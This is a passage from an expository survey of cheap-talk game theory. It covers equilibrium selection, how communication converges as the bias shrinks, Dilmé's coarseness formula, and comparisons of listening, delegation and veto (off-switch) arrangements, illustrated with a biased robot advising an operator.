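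The test also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. When the bias b is small, the robot's loss in the most informative equilibrium is at most about 2b in any state, so no new claim could gain it more than that. In the babbling equilibrium, a robot in the top state gains about 0.22 by claiming that the state is above 2/3.

*Equilibrium selection in experimental cheap talk games* (de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, 2015) proposes a graded criterion, in which an equilibrium's stability depends on how frequent and how large the credible deviations from it are. An earlier experiment, *For those about to talk we salute you* (de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, 2013), found that credible deviations affect how people play, and that the effect is gradual. A graded measure should remove the jump at zero bias, because deviations from the most informative equilibrium become negligible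 as the bias shrinks, while those from babbling do not.

### A test for the lowest state only

Chen and colleagues keep only a small part of Farrell's idea. An equilibrium meets their criterion, "no incentive to separate", if a sender in the lowest possible state does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew the state.

In the arm-speed example, the robot in the lowest state, 0, wants a speed of b. If the first interval has length ℓ, the robot gets ℓ/2, and if it revealed its state, it would get 0. It has no reason to reveal its state as long as ℓ/2 is at most 2b. Substituting the formula for ℓ gives b ≥ 1/(2N(N + 1)), which is also the condition under which no equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists, so only the most informative equilibrium meets it. At a bias of 0.01, the six-interval equilibrium has a first interval of 0.067, so the robot in state 0 gets 0.033. It would rather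 reveal its state and get 0, which is closer to the 0.01 it wants.

Chen and colleagues' theorems, like Crawford and Sobel's, do not cover zero bias, but their criterion's definition still applies there. With N equal intervals, a robot in state 0 gets 1/(2N) but would get 0, which it prefers, by revealing its state. The equilibrium therefore fails the criterion for every finite N, while full revelation passes because the robot has already revealed its state. Unlike neologism-proofness, this criterion therefore selects a sequence of equilibria that leads continuously to the common-payoff optimum.

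The lowest state has this privilege because a sender with an upward bias wants the receiver to think the state is somewhat higher than it is, so the receiver has least reason to doubt a message that the state is the lowest possible. Chen and colleagues formalize this by letting the sender prove that the state is no higher than some level. This seems harmless when the sender is tempted to exaggerate, and its only effect is to eliminate the equilibria that fail the test. If the sender could instead prove that the state is no *lower* than some level, a sender in the top state would prove it, then the sender just below would do the same, and so on down to full revelation at any bias.

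At zero bias, the argument about exaggeration no longer singles out the lowest state. The highest state would do equally well, but a middle one would not, since a robot whose best speed is 0.5 already gets that speed under babbling. The better justification at zero bias is that no sender wants the receiver to mistake its state for another, so letting a sender in any state reveal itself does no harm. If senders in every state can do this, every equilibrium with finitely many intervals fails.

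Chen and colleagues also derive the criterion from a game in which messages name states, the sender has a small probability of always telling the truth, and the receiver has a small probability of taking every message literally. As both probabilities go to zero, equilibria in which the sender sends higher messages in higher states can converge only to outcomes that satisfy the criterion. This derivation assumes more shared language than the criterion itself does, because a message such as "0.4" must have a literal meaning for honest senders to use. The result also depends on the restriction to ordered messages. Without that restriction, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game is the limit of equilibria of games with a small probability of honest players.

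### Ordered messages with many states

Gordon and colleagues apply the method of their two-state game to the full model. The players have a finite list of messages in a fixed order, higher states send weakly higher messages, and higher messages lead to weakly higher actions. The receiver must also interpret unused messages in a way that fits the order. If the sender uses only the middle one of three messages, the receiver has to interpret the low one as coming from the lowest state and the high one as coming from the highest.

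This last rule eliminates babbling, as the zero-bias case with two messages shows. Suppose the robot always sends the higher message, so that the border between the two messages is at 0. The operator sets a speed of 0.5 after the higher message and would set 0 after the lower one. The robot now prefers the lower message in every state below 0.25. If she adjusts to that border, her speeds become 0.125 and 0.625, and the robot moves the border to 0.375. The next border is 0.4375. Each round halves the border's distance from 0.5, where the two intervals are equal and the adjustment stops. The claim to be above 2/3 starts the same process with the border at 2/3, which falls to 7/12 and then on towards 0.5.

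For a positive bias, Gordon and colleagues prove that such sequences of best responses converge to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, as long as there are enough messages and the monotonicity condition holds. In their example with a bias of 0.05 and three messages, the borders settle at 4/30 and 14/30. If there are more messages than intervals, the sender uses only the highest ones, so an upward bias produces inflated language. At a bias of 0.01, an eighth message would supply the claim that counts against the seven-interval equilibrium under Farrell's test. The adjustments would therefore still lead back to seven intervals, with the lowest message unused.

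The same authors obtain this selection without any learning, by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. They track two sequences of best responses, one starting from the lowest strategies and the other from the highest. All other sequences remain between these two, and any strategy outside them eventually becomes dominated. When the two sequences meet, only one outcome is left. The order of deletion could matter for some ways of deleting strategies, so they use a slightly different definition of dominance to prove that it does not.

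Their theorem does not cover zero bias either. It assumes an upward bias and requires at least as many messages as the largest possible number of intervals. At zero bias that number is infinite, but the list of messages is finite. The paper's section on other biases mainly covers senders whose bias changes direction from one state to another, though it also notes that the construction of the two bounding sequences does not depend on the bias.

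The missing case can be calculated in the uniform–quadratic model. With N messages at zero bias, one round of adjustment by both players moves each border to half its old position plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Repeating this adjustment leads to equally spaced borders from any starting point, so the low and high sequences meet at N equal intervals. A planner limited to N messages would choose the same code, because unequal intervals always give a larger loss. The loss with equal intervals is 1/(12N²), which vanishes as N grows.

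The selected outcome is also continuous in the bias. With N messages and a small bias b, the kth border settles at k/N − 2k(N − k)b, which tends to k/N as b goes to zero. This is probably the most useful selection argument for a common-payoff game, because it shows how two parties could leave a babbling equilibrium by adjusting to each other. They must still agree on an order for the messages and interpret unused messages accordingly. Gordon and colleagues also concede that repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies makes strong predictions that do not match how people play some other games.

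### Small costs of misreporting

Sending a real report usually takes at least some effort. In Kartik's example, a sales agent forecasts demand for a manager. To misstate the forecast, the agent has to spend time making the numbers consistent. In the model, the sender submits a report that lowers the sender's payoff more the further it is from the truth, along with a message that has no direct effect on payoffs. Multiplying the payoff loss by a factor k and letting k shrink gives what Kartik calls almost-cheap talk.

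When the bias is positive and k is small, the sender makes the highest report in every state and conveys its information through the free messages. It never makes the lower reports, and Kartik's refinement requires the receiver to attribute the lowest one to the lowest state. A sender in that state can therefore reveal it by making the lowest report. Babbling fails for every positive k if a more informative equilibrium exists, and the most informative equilibrium survives once k is small enough. The costs give the reports a shared meaning, since each report is the least costly one to make in a particular state.

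What counts as "small enough" depends on the bias, b. If the cost of misreporting is k times the squared distance from the truth, Kartik's condition for the uniform–quadratic model becomes k ≤ ℓ(4b − ℓ)/4, where ℓ is again the length of the first interval. The right-hand side is never more than b², so at a bias of 0.01, k must be below about 0.0001. The order in which k and the bias shrink therefore matters. If k goes to zero first, the result is the familiar partition equilibrium with everyone making the same exaggerated report, but if the bias goes to zero while k stays fixed, the condition eventually fails.

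Kartik's assumptions exclude zero bias too, but misreporting costs also work against babbling there. If the operator ignored the reports, the robot would report the truth to minimize its misreporting cost, and she would then do better to use the reports. The robot also cannot make the same report in every state if higher reports never lead to lower speeds, because in at least one of the two end states it could report the truth at a lower cost and get a speed at least as good. At zero bias, truthful reporting incurs no misreporting cost and gives both parties what they want, so it is an equilibrium at any k.

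*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) makes it costly for the sender to depart from a private anchor, which may differ from the truth by a random error. For example, an auditor may have to justify a published rating against an internal score that outsiders never see. As the cost of departing from the anchor goes to zero at a fixed positive bias, there are equilibria in which the receiver learns almost everything. At exactly zero cost, the game is ordinary cheap talk again, with its interval and babbling equilibria. The discontinuity is therefore in the cost, with the bias held fixed.

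This happens because the robot exaggerates more when the penalty for misreporting is smaller. Its reports for different states then move so far apart that the random error in the anchor hardly matters by comparison. The operator can undo the exaggeration because the robot would be penalized for exaggerating further. She could not do this when misreporting carried no penalty.

For uniform states and squared losses, Bertomeu's formula implies that the sender's expected penalty for misreporting tends to the bias, b. When b is 0.01, this limit is about three times the sender's entire loss in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium.

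The general proof assumes that the receiver's response approaches the full-information response as costs vanish, which is already much of the conclusion. Bertomeu also gives an example with normally distributed states that does not need this assumption and includes zero bias. When the state and the anchor error both have a variance of 1, the receiver's expected squared error is 0.28 for a cost parameter of 1 and 0.0001 for a cost parameter of 0.01, regardless of the bias.

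Bertomeu considers only equilibria in which the receiver's action rises continuously with the report. Like Gordon and colleagues, Bertomeu therefore assumes that the parties agree on the direction of the scale. They need not agree on what each report means, since the same report can mean different things to senders with different anchors. At a given cost, the random error in the anchors leaves the receiver with a loss that does not vanish when interests coincide. Bertomeu also finds that when the bias is low enough, both parties prefer free messages alone to free messages combined with anchored reports.

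## 2000 to 2022: proofs that full revelation is the limit, and the rate of approach

In most applications, unlike in the uniform–quadratic model, some states are more likely than others, and the bias may vary by state. This makes it less obvious whether the intervals of the most informative equilibrium still become arbitrarily short as the bias shrinks and, if so, how fast the receiver's loss falls.

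### Two convergence theorems

Spector settled the first of these questions for a broad family of games. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) describes them as games in which the sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus ε·v, where v is a fixed function of the state and the action, and ε shrinks to zero. Suppose the robot's designers reward it with ε for each unit of arm speed. Its payoff is then −(a − t)² + εa, which is highest at a = t + ε/2, so the reward creates a constant bias of ε/2. A different v could make the robot overstate high speeds and understate low ones.

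The theorem means that for any length Δ > 0, if ε is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which every interval is shorter than Δ. The operator sets a speed inside the interval that the robot reports, so her error is below Δ in every state. This gives continuity of actions as well as loss.

Agastya and colleagues proved almost full revelation for Crawford and Sobel's general model, where the sender's payoff need not have Spector's additive form.

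Convergence occurs mainly because a smooth payoff is approximately quadratic near its peak. When intervals are short, the equilibrium conditions are therefore nearly those of the uniform–quadratic model, and neighbouring intervals differ in length only by about four times the bias, plus a term proportional to the squared length.

These differences add up to little. In the uniform–quadratic model with a bias of 0.0001, suppose the first interval is 0.0102 long. Each later interval is 0.0004 longer than the one before, so fifty of them fill the range exactly, and the last is only 0.03 long. In general, if interval lengths are of the order of the square root of the bias, it takes about one over that square root intervals to cover the range. The length changes at each step by an amount of the order of the bias, so the total change is also of the order of the square root. Adjusting the first border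 slightly then completes an equilibrium, as in Crawford and Sobel's construction.

### An equation for the length of the intervals

Dilmé's 2022 paper on small conflicts of interest uses this kind of argument to derive a formula for the length of the interval around each state. The bias in state t is βb(t), where β is the size of the bias and b(t) is its shape. The shape stays fixed as β goes to zero. For a constant bias, b(t) = 1 and β is the bias itself. The state can have any smooth density f that is positive everywhere, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that party's ideal action.

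When the bias size β is small, the squared length of an interval is roughly proportional to β. Dilmé divides the squared length by β and calls the limit as β approaches zero the coarseness of communication, c(t). For example, if the coarseness is 4 and β is 0.01, the interval is about √0.04 = 0.2 long.

With equally likely states, the equation for c follows from two neighbouring intervals of lengths L and L′. The operator sets the midpoint of each, so if their border is at t, the indifference condition from the standard model gives

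L′ − L = 4βb(t).

Multiplying both sides by L′ + L gives

L′² − L² = 4βb(t)(L + L′).

Dividing by β gives the change in coarseness from one interval to the next, which is 4b(t)(L + L′). The midpoints of the two intervals are (L + L′)/2 apart. Coarseness therefore changes at a rate of 8b(t) per unit of distance, and as the intervals shrink this becomes the differential equation

c′(t) = 8b(t).

A constant bias gives c(t) = 8t in the most informative equilibrium, the approximation that matched the exact intervals and the b/3 loss earlier. Dilmé checks it with a sequence of biases for which the exact borders are easy to calculate. At a bias of 0.005 there are ten intervals, with borders at the squares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. The interval from 0.25 to 0.36 has a squared length of 0.0121, or 2.42 times the bias. The formula 8t gives 2.44 at the interval's midpoint, 0.305.

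When some states are likelier than others, the operator no longer sets the midpoint. If the density rises across an interval, the higher states in it are more probable, so their average lies above the midpoint, by about L²f′/(12f). This shift is tiny, but because L² is about βc, it equals βf′c/(12f), which is of the same order as the robot's bias. It therefore cannot be ignored even in the limit. Dilmé calls it the receiver's endogenous bias. Including it in the indifference condition gives

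c′ = 8(b − f′c/(12f)).

An operator who already leans towards higher speeds gives the robot less reason to exaggerate, so the intervals lengthen more slowly. If lower speeds are more likely, she leans towards them, and the intervals lengthen even when the robot has no bias.

Inside a short interval, the expected squared error is close to L²/12, or βc/12. Averaging over all states gives

receiver loss ≈ β∫c(t)f(t)dt/12.

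The integral depends on the distribution and on the shape of the bias, but not on its size. Loss therefore falls in proportion to the bias in smooth cheap-talk games generally, as it did in the uniform–quadratic model, and only the factor of one third is specific to that model. The sender's loss is the same to first order, because the two losses differ by the squared bias, which is of order β².

Dilmé also proves that no equilibrium approaches full revelation faster than this, because the longest interval can never shrink faster than √β. In a stretch of states where the bias is positive, each interval must be shorter than the one above it by an amount of order β. If the longest interval shrank faster than √β, the stretch would contain far more than 1/√β intervals, and after enough steps down the required length would be negative, which is impossible.

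### The state that the sender communicates best

The differential equation determines c only once a starting value is given. In the uniform–quadratic model, for example, both c(t) = 8t and c(t) = 8t + 3 solve it. Dilmé shows that every nonnegative solution describes a possible sequence of equilibria, with higher solutions giving longer intervals in every state. Two solutions cannot cross, so the efficient equilibria, those that no other equilibrium improves on for both parties, follow the lowest nonnegative solution.

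That solution touches zero at some state t\*, which Dilmé calls the communicable state. The length of every state's interval goes to zero in the limit, but the interval containing t\* shrinks faster than √β. With a constant upward bias, t\* is 0. When that bias is 0.005, the lowest interval is 0.01 long and the highest is 0.19.

Once we know t\*, the full solution is

c(t) = 8∫b(s)f(s)^(2/3)ds / f(t)^(2/3),

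where the integral runs from t\* to t. Coarseness accumulates as we move away from t\*, and the bias at a given state affects only the states beyond it.

Only a few states can be t\*. It can be the bottom of the range if the bias there is not negative, or the top if the bias there is not positive. It can also be an interior state where the two parties agree, provided that on either side of it the sender wants more extreme actions than the receiver does. Dilmé calls this an outward bias. A sender with this bias can communicate precisely about states near the point of agreement but must be vague about the extremes. If the sender instead wants actions closer to the point of agreement, the bias is inward and that point cannot be t\*.

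### When high states are likelier

Suppose the correct arm speed t has density f(t) = 2t on [0, 1], so high speeds are correct more often than low ones, and the robot has a constant bias. Then f′/f = 1/t, and the equation becomes c′ = 8 − 2c/(3t). Trying c = kt gives k = 8 − 2k/3, so k = 4.8. The loss is β times the integral of 4.8t · 2t/12 from 0 to 1, which is about 0.27β.

(A density of 2t is zero at the bottom of the range, which Dilmé's assumptions rule out, but the paper notes that coarseness converges to this value as permitted densities approach it.)

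At a bias of 0.01, solving the exact indifference conditions for this density gives an operator's loss of 0.00264, close to the approximate value of 0.00267. The solution has nine intervals, the longest about 0.21, compared with seven intervals and a longest of 0.26 for equally likely states.

Dilmé also considers the reverse distribution, with density 2(1 − t), where the operator's lean towards low speeds widens the gap between her and the robot. The table compares all three cases for a constant bias of β:

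| Density | Coarseness at t = 0.5 | Receiver loss | Loss from babbling | Loss as share of babbling loss at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2t (high states likelier) | 2.4 | 0.27β | 0.056 | 4.8% |
| 1 (all equally likely) | 4 | 0.33β | 0.083 | 4.0% |
| 2(1 − t) (low states likelier) | 5.2 | 0.33β | 0.056 | 6.0% |

When low states are likelier, every interval above the bottom one is longer than with equally likely states. The average loss is still the same, because the states with the longest intervals are rare. When high states are likelier, the intervals are shorter throughout and the loss is smaller. But the operator would also lose less without any advice, because she starts out less uncertain. Equally likely states are the most favourable of the three cases when the loss is measured relative to the loss without advice.

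### Reducing the bias in some states only

If a developer shrinks the bias by the same factor in every state, coarseness falls by that factor everywhere, and so does the loss. Uniform reductions therefore always help when the bias is small, but reductions confined to some states can increase the loss.

In Dilmé's example, a central banker announces the state of the economy to the private sector. Firms want to invest the amount t that suits current conditions. The banker also cares about a long-term goal, and so wants investment closer to that goal than current conditions alone would justify. The banker's bias is therefore inward, meaning upward when t is below the goal and downward when t is above it.

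For example, if the goal is 0.6, all states are equally likely, and the shape of the bias is b(t) = 0.6 − t, then coarseness is 4.8t − 4t². It rises from zero at t = 0 to 1.44 at the goal, then falls to 0.8 at t = 1. The banker is vaguest about the state in which banker and firms agree, because vagueness there stops the banker from shifting other reports towards it.

Now suppose that a new banker has the same bias below 0.6 but half as much above it. Above the goal, the old banker's downward bias made each interval shorter than the one below. With less bias, the intervals shrink more slowly, so high states end up in longer intervals than before. Below the goal nothing changes. The new banker agrees more closely with the firms and gives them worse information:

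| Bias kept below 0.6 | Bias kept above 0.6 | Communicable state | Receiver loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 0 | 0.089β |
| all | half | 0 | 0.092β |
| all | almost none | 0 | 0.096β |
| half | half | 0 | 0.044β |
| half | all | 0 | 0.041β |
| four ninths | all | 0 and 1 | 0.036β |
| almost none | all | 1 | 0.046β |

If the banker's bias almost disappears above 0.6, coarseness stays near 1.44 up to the highest state. The top interval is then about a third longer than under the original banker, even though the firms and the new banker agree almost perfectly about the highest state.

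Reducing the bias only for states below the goal of 0.6 lowers the loss at first, because the intervals grow less before they reach the goal. Halving the bias only there is slightly better than halving it everywhere, since the unreduced downward bias above the goal continues to shorten the intervals. But the loss falls only until the bias below the goal is four ninths of its original size. At that point coarseness reaches zero at the top of the range, and the communicable state jumps from 0 to 1. Reducing the bias below the goal any further raises the loss again, from 0.036β towards 0.046β.

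Dilmé's general rule covers any reduction in bias that leaves the communicable state, t\*, unchanged. In any state, coarseness never increases when the bias is reduced where it points away from t\*, and never decreases when the bias is reduced where it points towards t\*. In the original banker's case t\* is 0, so the upward bias in low states points away from t\* and the downward bias in high states points towards it.

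A sender who always wants higher actions than the receiver has t\* at the bottom, so the bias points away from t\* everywhere and every reduction in the bias helps. One example is a robot that wants the arm to run too fast in all states. A robot that prefers moderate speeds is like the banker, and correcting only its reluctance to recommend high speeds would make its reports about those speeds less precise. If its designers then shrank the bias toward zero in every state, the operator's loss would still go to zero, but the loss could rise along the way.

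The direction of the bias can matter as much as its size. If the firms knew the state and the banker chose the level of investment, the distance between the two parties' ideal actions would be unchanged in every state, but the bias would be outward and t\* would be 0.6. The loss would be 0.031β instead of 0.089β. Dilmé proves that when the states are equally likely, the assignment of roles that makes the bias increase with the state is never worse than the reverse. In another of Dilmé's examples, two workers with different costs of effort share a project, and one reports how much effort is best while the other decides. The bias is proportional to t, and the loss is twice as large when the worker with the higher cost is the sender.

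### What convergence requires

These results need smooth payoffs, but not quadratic ones. Dilmé extends the coarseness equation to payoffs with three derivatives, adding terms for how sharply the receiver's payoff falls around its peak in different states and for how lopsided each party's payoff is. For example, if mistakes hurt the operator more at high speeds, her choice shifts upward, just as it would if high speeds were more likely. The loss remains proportional to β. Smoothness is essential because a kink at the ideal action can keep communication coarse even when the bias is arbitrarily small (Dilmé 2023).

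Both parties must also know the bias exactly, including how it varies across states, because the operator needs it to locate the borders. The state and the action must each be a single number, and there must be only one receiver, who has no private information about the state. In *Who Says What* (2026), public messages between two players with nearly identical goals stay coarse if a third listener's goal is far from theirs. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites Ishida and Shimizu's result that when the receiver's own information is accurate enough, no informative equilibrium exists even if preferences are close.

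The last requirement concerns the choice of equilibrium. Dilmé's main formulas describe efficient equilibria and do not depend on the monotonicity condition behind Crawford and Sobel's ranking. Even without that condition, the equilibria with the most intervals have nearly the same payoffs as the efficient ones when the bias is small.

The loss can converge to zero even if the parties don't play the most informative equilibrium. In the uniform–quadratic model, using half the possible number of intervals gives a loss of about 0.71β instead of 0.33β, which still falls in proportion to the bias. If the number of intervals, N, grows more slowly than 1/√β, the loss falls more slowly, at a rate of 1/N². The bias then has less and less influence on where the borders lie, and the intervals approach those that a planner with N messages would choose at zero bias, which are shorter where states are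 more likely.

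## 2002 to 2014: keeping the decision, handing it over, or keeping a veto

At zero bias, it makes no difference whether the operator sets the arm speed after hearing the robot's full report or lets the robot set it. With a small bias, the operator does better to let the robot set it.

Her loss is b² if the robot decides, and about b/3 in the most informative equilibrium if she decides after hearing its report, so the ratio between the two grows as the bias shrinks:

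| Bias b | Loss if the operator decides after talk | Loss if the robot decides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.0784 | 0.0576 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00330 | 0.000100 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 0.000333 | 0.000001 | 333 |

### Why delegation beats listening

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this ranking holds beyond the uniform–quadratic model. A principal does better by handing control to a better-informed agent than by communicating with them, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, worked out the uniform–quadratic case in parallel, with access to an early draft of Dessein's paper. Ottaviani had in mind a financial adviser who earns commission on whatever the client invests.

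In that case the proof is one subtraction. With N intervals, the loss from talk exceeds the loss from delegation by

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3,

which is positive for every N of 2 or more. Delegation therefore wins whenever informative talk is possible. It also beats babbling, with its loss of 1/12, until b reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the robot can tell the operator nothing she would believe, and she should still let it choose the speed. (Ottaviani also reports that the loss from talk shrinks only with the square root of the bias. That rate comes from a misprint, 12N where the formula needs 12N².)

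If the operator delegates, the robot always goes too fast by exactly b. If she listens to the robot and sets the speed herself, she is right on average, but at a bias of 0.01 her typical error is 0.057. She does better than the robot only when the best speed lies within 0.01 of the speed she sets, which is true in 14 per cent of states. The robot prefers delegation in every state because it then gets exactly the speed it wants.

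Delegation works only if she cannot adjust the dial afterwards. If she can, the robot's choice of speed is just another report, and the robot has the same reason to exaggerate as before. Ottaviani treats delegation as a simple form of commitment in which the receiver promises not to use what the sender's choice reveals.

She can do slightly better by delegating with a limit. Ottaviani credits the economist Bengt Holmström with showing that the best limit in this model is a cap on the speed at 1 − b. Under the cap, the robot sets 1 − b whenever the best speed is above 1 − 2b, and 1 − b is the average of those best speeds. Her loss falls to b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.01, this is a reduction of only 1.3 per cent, so almost all of the benefit comes from handing over the decision.

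### An off switch as a veto

An operator with an off switch can stop what the robot proposes but can't replace it with her own choice. Economists call this a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff compared with full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The exception arises because an operator with a veto can always reject everything, so her loss never exceeds the loss from the default, which is the outcome after a rejection. If the default is a speed of 0.5, that ceiling is 1/12, while the loss from delegation keeps growing with the bias. In the extreme case, the agent wants the same thing whatever the state. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, by Hu and Lei, shows that a veto can then be the best arrangement if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risk in departing from the default.

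The reason a veto hurts at a small bias is less obvious. *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) describes all the equilibria of the veto game, so we can calculate the loss exactly. If the bias is 0.01, the default speed is 0.5 and the best speed is 0.502, the robot wants 0.512. An operator who knew this would reject the proposal, because 0.5 is closer to 0.502. The robot therefore cannot propose its favourite speed when the best speed is just above the default.

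In the most informative equilibrium, the robot gets the speed it wants when the best speed is below 0.49 or above 0.53. In between, the arm runs at one of only three speeds:

| Best speed | Speed of the arm | Operator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.50 | b²/3 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.52 | 4b²/3 |
| 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.54 | 7b²/3 |

She accepts 0.52 because the best speed then averages 0.51, which is as close to 0.52 as to the default. The veto helps her in the first row, where the robot would otherwise go 0.01 too fast, but hurts her in the other two, where the robot has to overshoot to get a proposal accepted. When the states are equally likely, the veto hurts her more than it helps, and her total loss is b² + 4b³/3.

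At a bias of 0.01, the veto makes her loss only 1.3 per cent larger than under delegation, which is still far smaller than her loss when she listens to the robot and then chooses freely. That loss is larger because she can answer each message with any speed she likes, which gives the robot a reason to slant every report, and not because she has the final say. The robot's own expected loss under the veto is also small, at 4b³/3, or about 0.0000013, compared with 0.0034 when she sets the speed herself.

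An actual off switch would stop the arm, so the default would be a speed of 0. The formulas of Lubensky and Schmidbauer then give a loss of b² + 2b³/3 in the most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 0.01, the robot proposes 0.01 when the best speed is below 0.01, 0.03 when it is between 0.01 and 0.02, and its own preferred speed otherwise. The operator never presses the switch. It only distorts the robot's proposals in the lowest 2 per cent of states, so she would do very slightly better without it.

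### Why Marino's veto wins

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite ranking. In the model, an agent needs the principal's approval for an investment, much as school districts in Oregon and New York need voters to approve their spending plans. The veto beats delegation at any feasible difference in preferences if the threat of rejection makes the agent drop low-quality projects it would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are likely enough.

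Marino and others had attributed the disagreement with Dessein to the default, which is low in Marino's model and high in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that the distribution of states matters instead. They keep the equilibrium in the table above and change only how likely each row is. Neither party's incentives change as long as the states within each row remain equally likely. But if most of the probability lies in the first row, where the veto helps, the operator prefers the veto to delegation, whether the default is high or low.

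Given the errors in the table, the veto is better exactly when the probability of the first row exceeds half that of the second plus twice that of the third. With equally likely speeds, the first row has a probability of 0.01, which would have to exceed 0.03.

This also limits what the example implies about small biases. As the bias shrinks, the three rows move toward the default, and any smooth distribution with positive density there becomes nearly even across them, so the condition eventually fails. The veto would remain better in this equilibrium only if the cases in which it helps became concentrated ever closer to the default.

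The default still matters somewhat, even when all states are equally likely. If it is 1 − b, the veto reproduces the best capped delegation, with a loss of b² − 4b³/3, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that both parties prefer this equilibrium to any other veto equilibrium. They also note that when the default is in the middle of the range, the most informative equilibrium is not the best one for the receiver. In another equilibrium, the robot proposes a speed of 1 − b in all the highest states, and the receiver's loss is b², the same as under delegation. "Usually hurts" is a fair summary of Dessein's result for small biases, but in this model the differences in loss are of order b³.

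### When the only choice is to go ahead or stop

In the original warehouse problem, the only choice is whether the grab goes ahead, not at what speed. Let u be the grab's value to the operator, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and known only to the robot. Stopping is worth 0. If the grab goes ahead, the robot receives u plus a bonus δ, so it wants the grab whenever u is above −δ.

Suppose it recommends the grab in exactly those cases. An operator who hears the recommendation expects a value of (1 − δ)/2, which is positive as long as δ is below 1, so she agrees. When the robot advises against the grab, she expects −(1 + δ)/2 and stops it. The robot gets the outcome it wants in every state and has no reason to lie. The only mistakes are grabs with u between −δ and 0. They have a probability of δ/2 and an average harm of δ/2, so

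receiver loss = δ²/4.

Without advice she would lose 1/4, so a bonus of δ reduces the value of the robot's knowledge to her by only a fraction δ², or 1 per cent when the bonus is 0.1.

If she handed over the decision, the robot would make the same grabs, and her loss would again be δ²/4. A veto gives the same result because stopping is the only alternative to what the robot proposes. All three arrangements give her the same loss at every bonus below 1, including zero.

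Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove the equivalence in a model where a well-informed agent sees a noisy signal of whether a project is good or bad. Both parties gain from a good project and lose from a bad one, and the agent gets an extra benefit when a good one goes ahead. Their examples include loan officers who earn a reward for each completed loan while the bank's underwriters make the final decision. Whenever talk is informative, it leads to the same decisions as delegation, and when it isn't, the principal does strictly better by keeping the decision. The model therefore has no counterpart to the range between 0.25 and 0.29, where the robot should have set the speed even though it could tell the operator nothing.

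In this model, the principal can follow the agent's advice even when the agent is heavily biased. Suppose one project in three is good, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and the signal has the linear form Garfagnini and colleagues use in their examples. Without advice, the principal would reject every project. The paper's formulas imply that she follows the agent's recommendations until the agent's extra reward reaches three times the gain from a good project. If she would instead accept without advice, she follows the recommendations however large the bias is.

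They attribute the contrast with Dessein to the number of outcomes the agent can try to bring about. With a graded action, the agent is always tempted to report something slightly higher. With two actions, a report can only affect which one is taken, so the agent has far fewer temptations to misreport. The agent's bias also shifts the average outcome in its favor in the two-action model. The grab goes ahead with probability (1 + δ)/2 instead of 1/2, whereas in the graded model the operator's average speed is 0.5 whatever the bias.

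To compare the losses on one scale, suppose that the robot in the graded model earns δ for each unit of speed, which gives it a bias of δ/2:

| Arrangement | Graded speed | Go or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides after talk | about δ/6 | δ²/4 |
| Robot decides | δ²/4 | δ²/4 |

Three of the entries match exactly partly by luck, since the loss in the go-or-stop case depends on how likely values of u near zero are. The difference in rates is not luck. Every entry goes to zero as the bonus does, so the common-payoff result is the limit in both columns, but the operator's loss from keeping the decision is first-order in the bonus only in the graded case.

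### A dial with steps

A go-or-stop decision is an extreme case of limited choice, and we can use the uniform–quadratic model to study cases between that and a free choice of speed. Suppose the operator's dial has steps of 2b, so with a bias of 0.01 she can choose only 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1. The robot recommends the setting nearest to the speed it wants. When it recommends 0.52, the best speed is somewhere between 0.50 and 0.52. She would choose 0.51 if she could, but it isn't on the dial, and 0.50 and 0.52 are equally good for her. She therefore has no reason to reject the advice, and with slightly wider steps she would strictly prefer to follow it.

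Her error is then anywhere between 0 and 2b, and her loss is 4b²/3. At a bias of 0.01, she uses 50 speeds instead of seven, and her loss is 0.00013, about 25 times lower than with a dial she can turn to any speed. So listening leads to a large loss only when she can make adjustments finer than the disagreement. Garfagnini and colleagues mention related work showing that a receiver can gain by committing in advance to a restricted set of actions.

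A human who can rewrite every detail of an AI's plan is like the operator with the smooth dial, while one who can only approve or stop the plan is closer to having a veto. In these models, a small known bias causes a smaller loss when the human can only approve or stop the plan.

### A bias of unknown direction, and other omissions

All of these comparisons assume that the receiver knows the bias. Ottaviani considers a sender whose bias is equally likely to be b or −b, and finds that the ranking reverses. Suppose the bias is 0.01 in either direction and the robot reports that it wants a speed of 0.50. The best speed for the operator is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, so her best response is to set 0.50. She has to depart from the report only near the ends of the range, because she sets nothing below b or above 1 − b. Her loss is b² − 4b³/3, so talk now beats simple delegation at every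 bias up to 1/2. At a bias of 0.01, not knowing its direction cuts her loss under talk from 0.0033 to 0.0001.

The reversal occurs only if the bias averages zero. Ottaviani conjectures that delegation is still better for small biases if the receiver knows the bias is positive but is unsure of its size. That assumption is probably more natural for a robot with a bonus for completed picks.

The loss also depends on how operators interpret the robot's report. Suppose a fraction q of them set whatever speed the robot names, the rest are strategic, and the robot cannot tell which kind it faces. Ottaviani shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the robot reports t + b/q. Strategic operators subtract b/q and set exactly the right speed. Literal operators run the arm b/q too fast, so the average loss across all operators is b²/q. With a bias of 0.01 and one literal operator in ten, that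 average is 0.001, less than a third of the loss when every operator is strategic. Literal operators bear all of this loss, however, and as they become rarer at a fixed bias, the robot exaggerates more and the average loss grows without limit.

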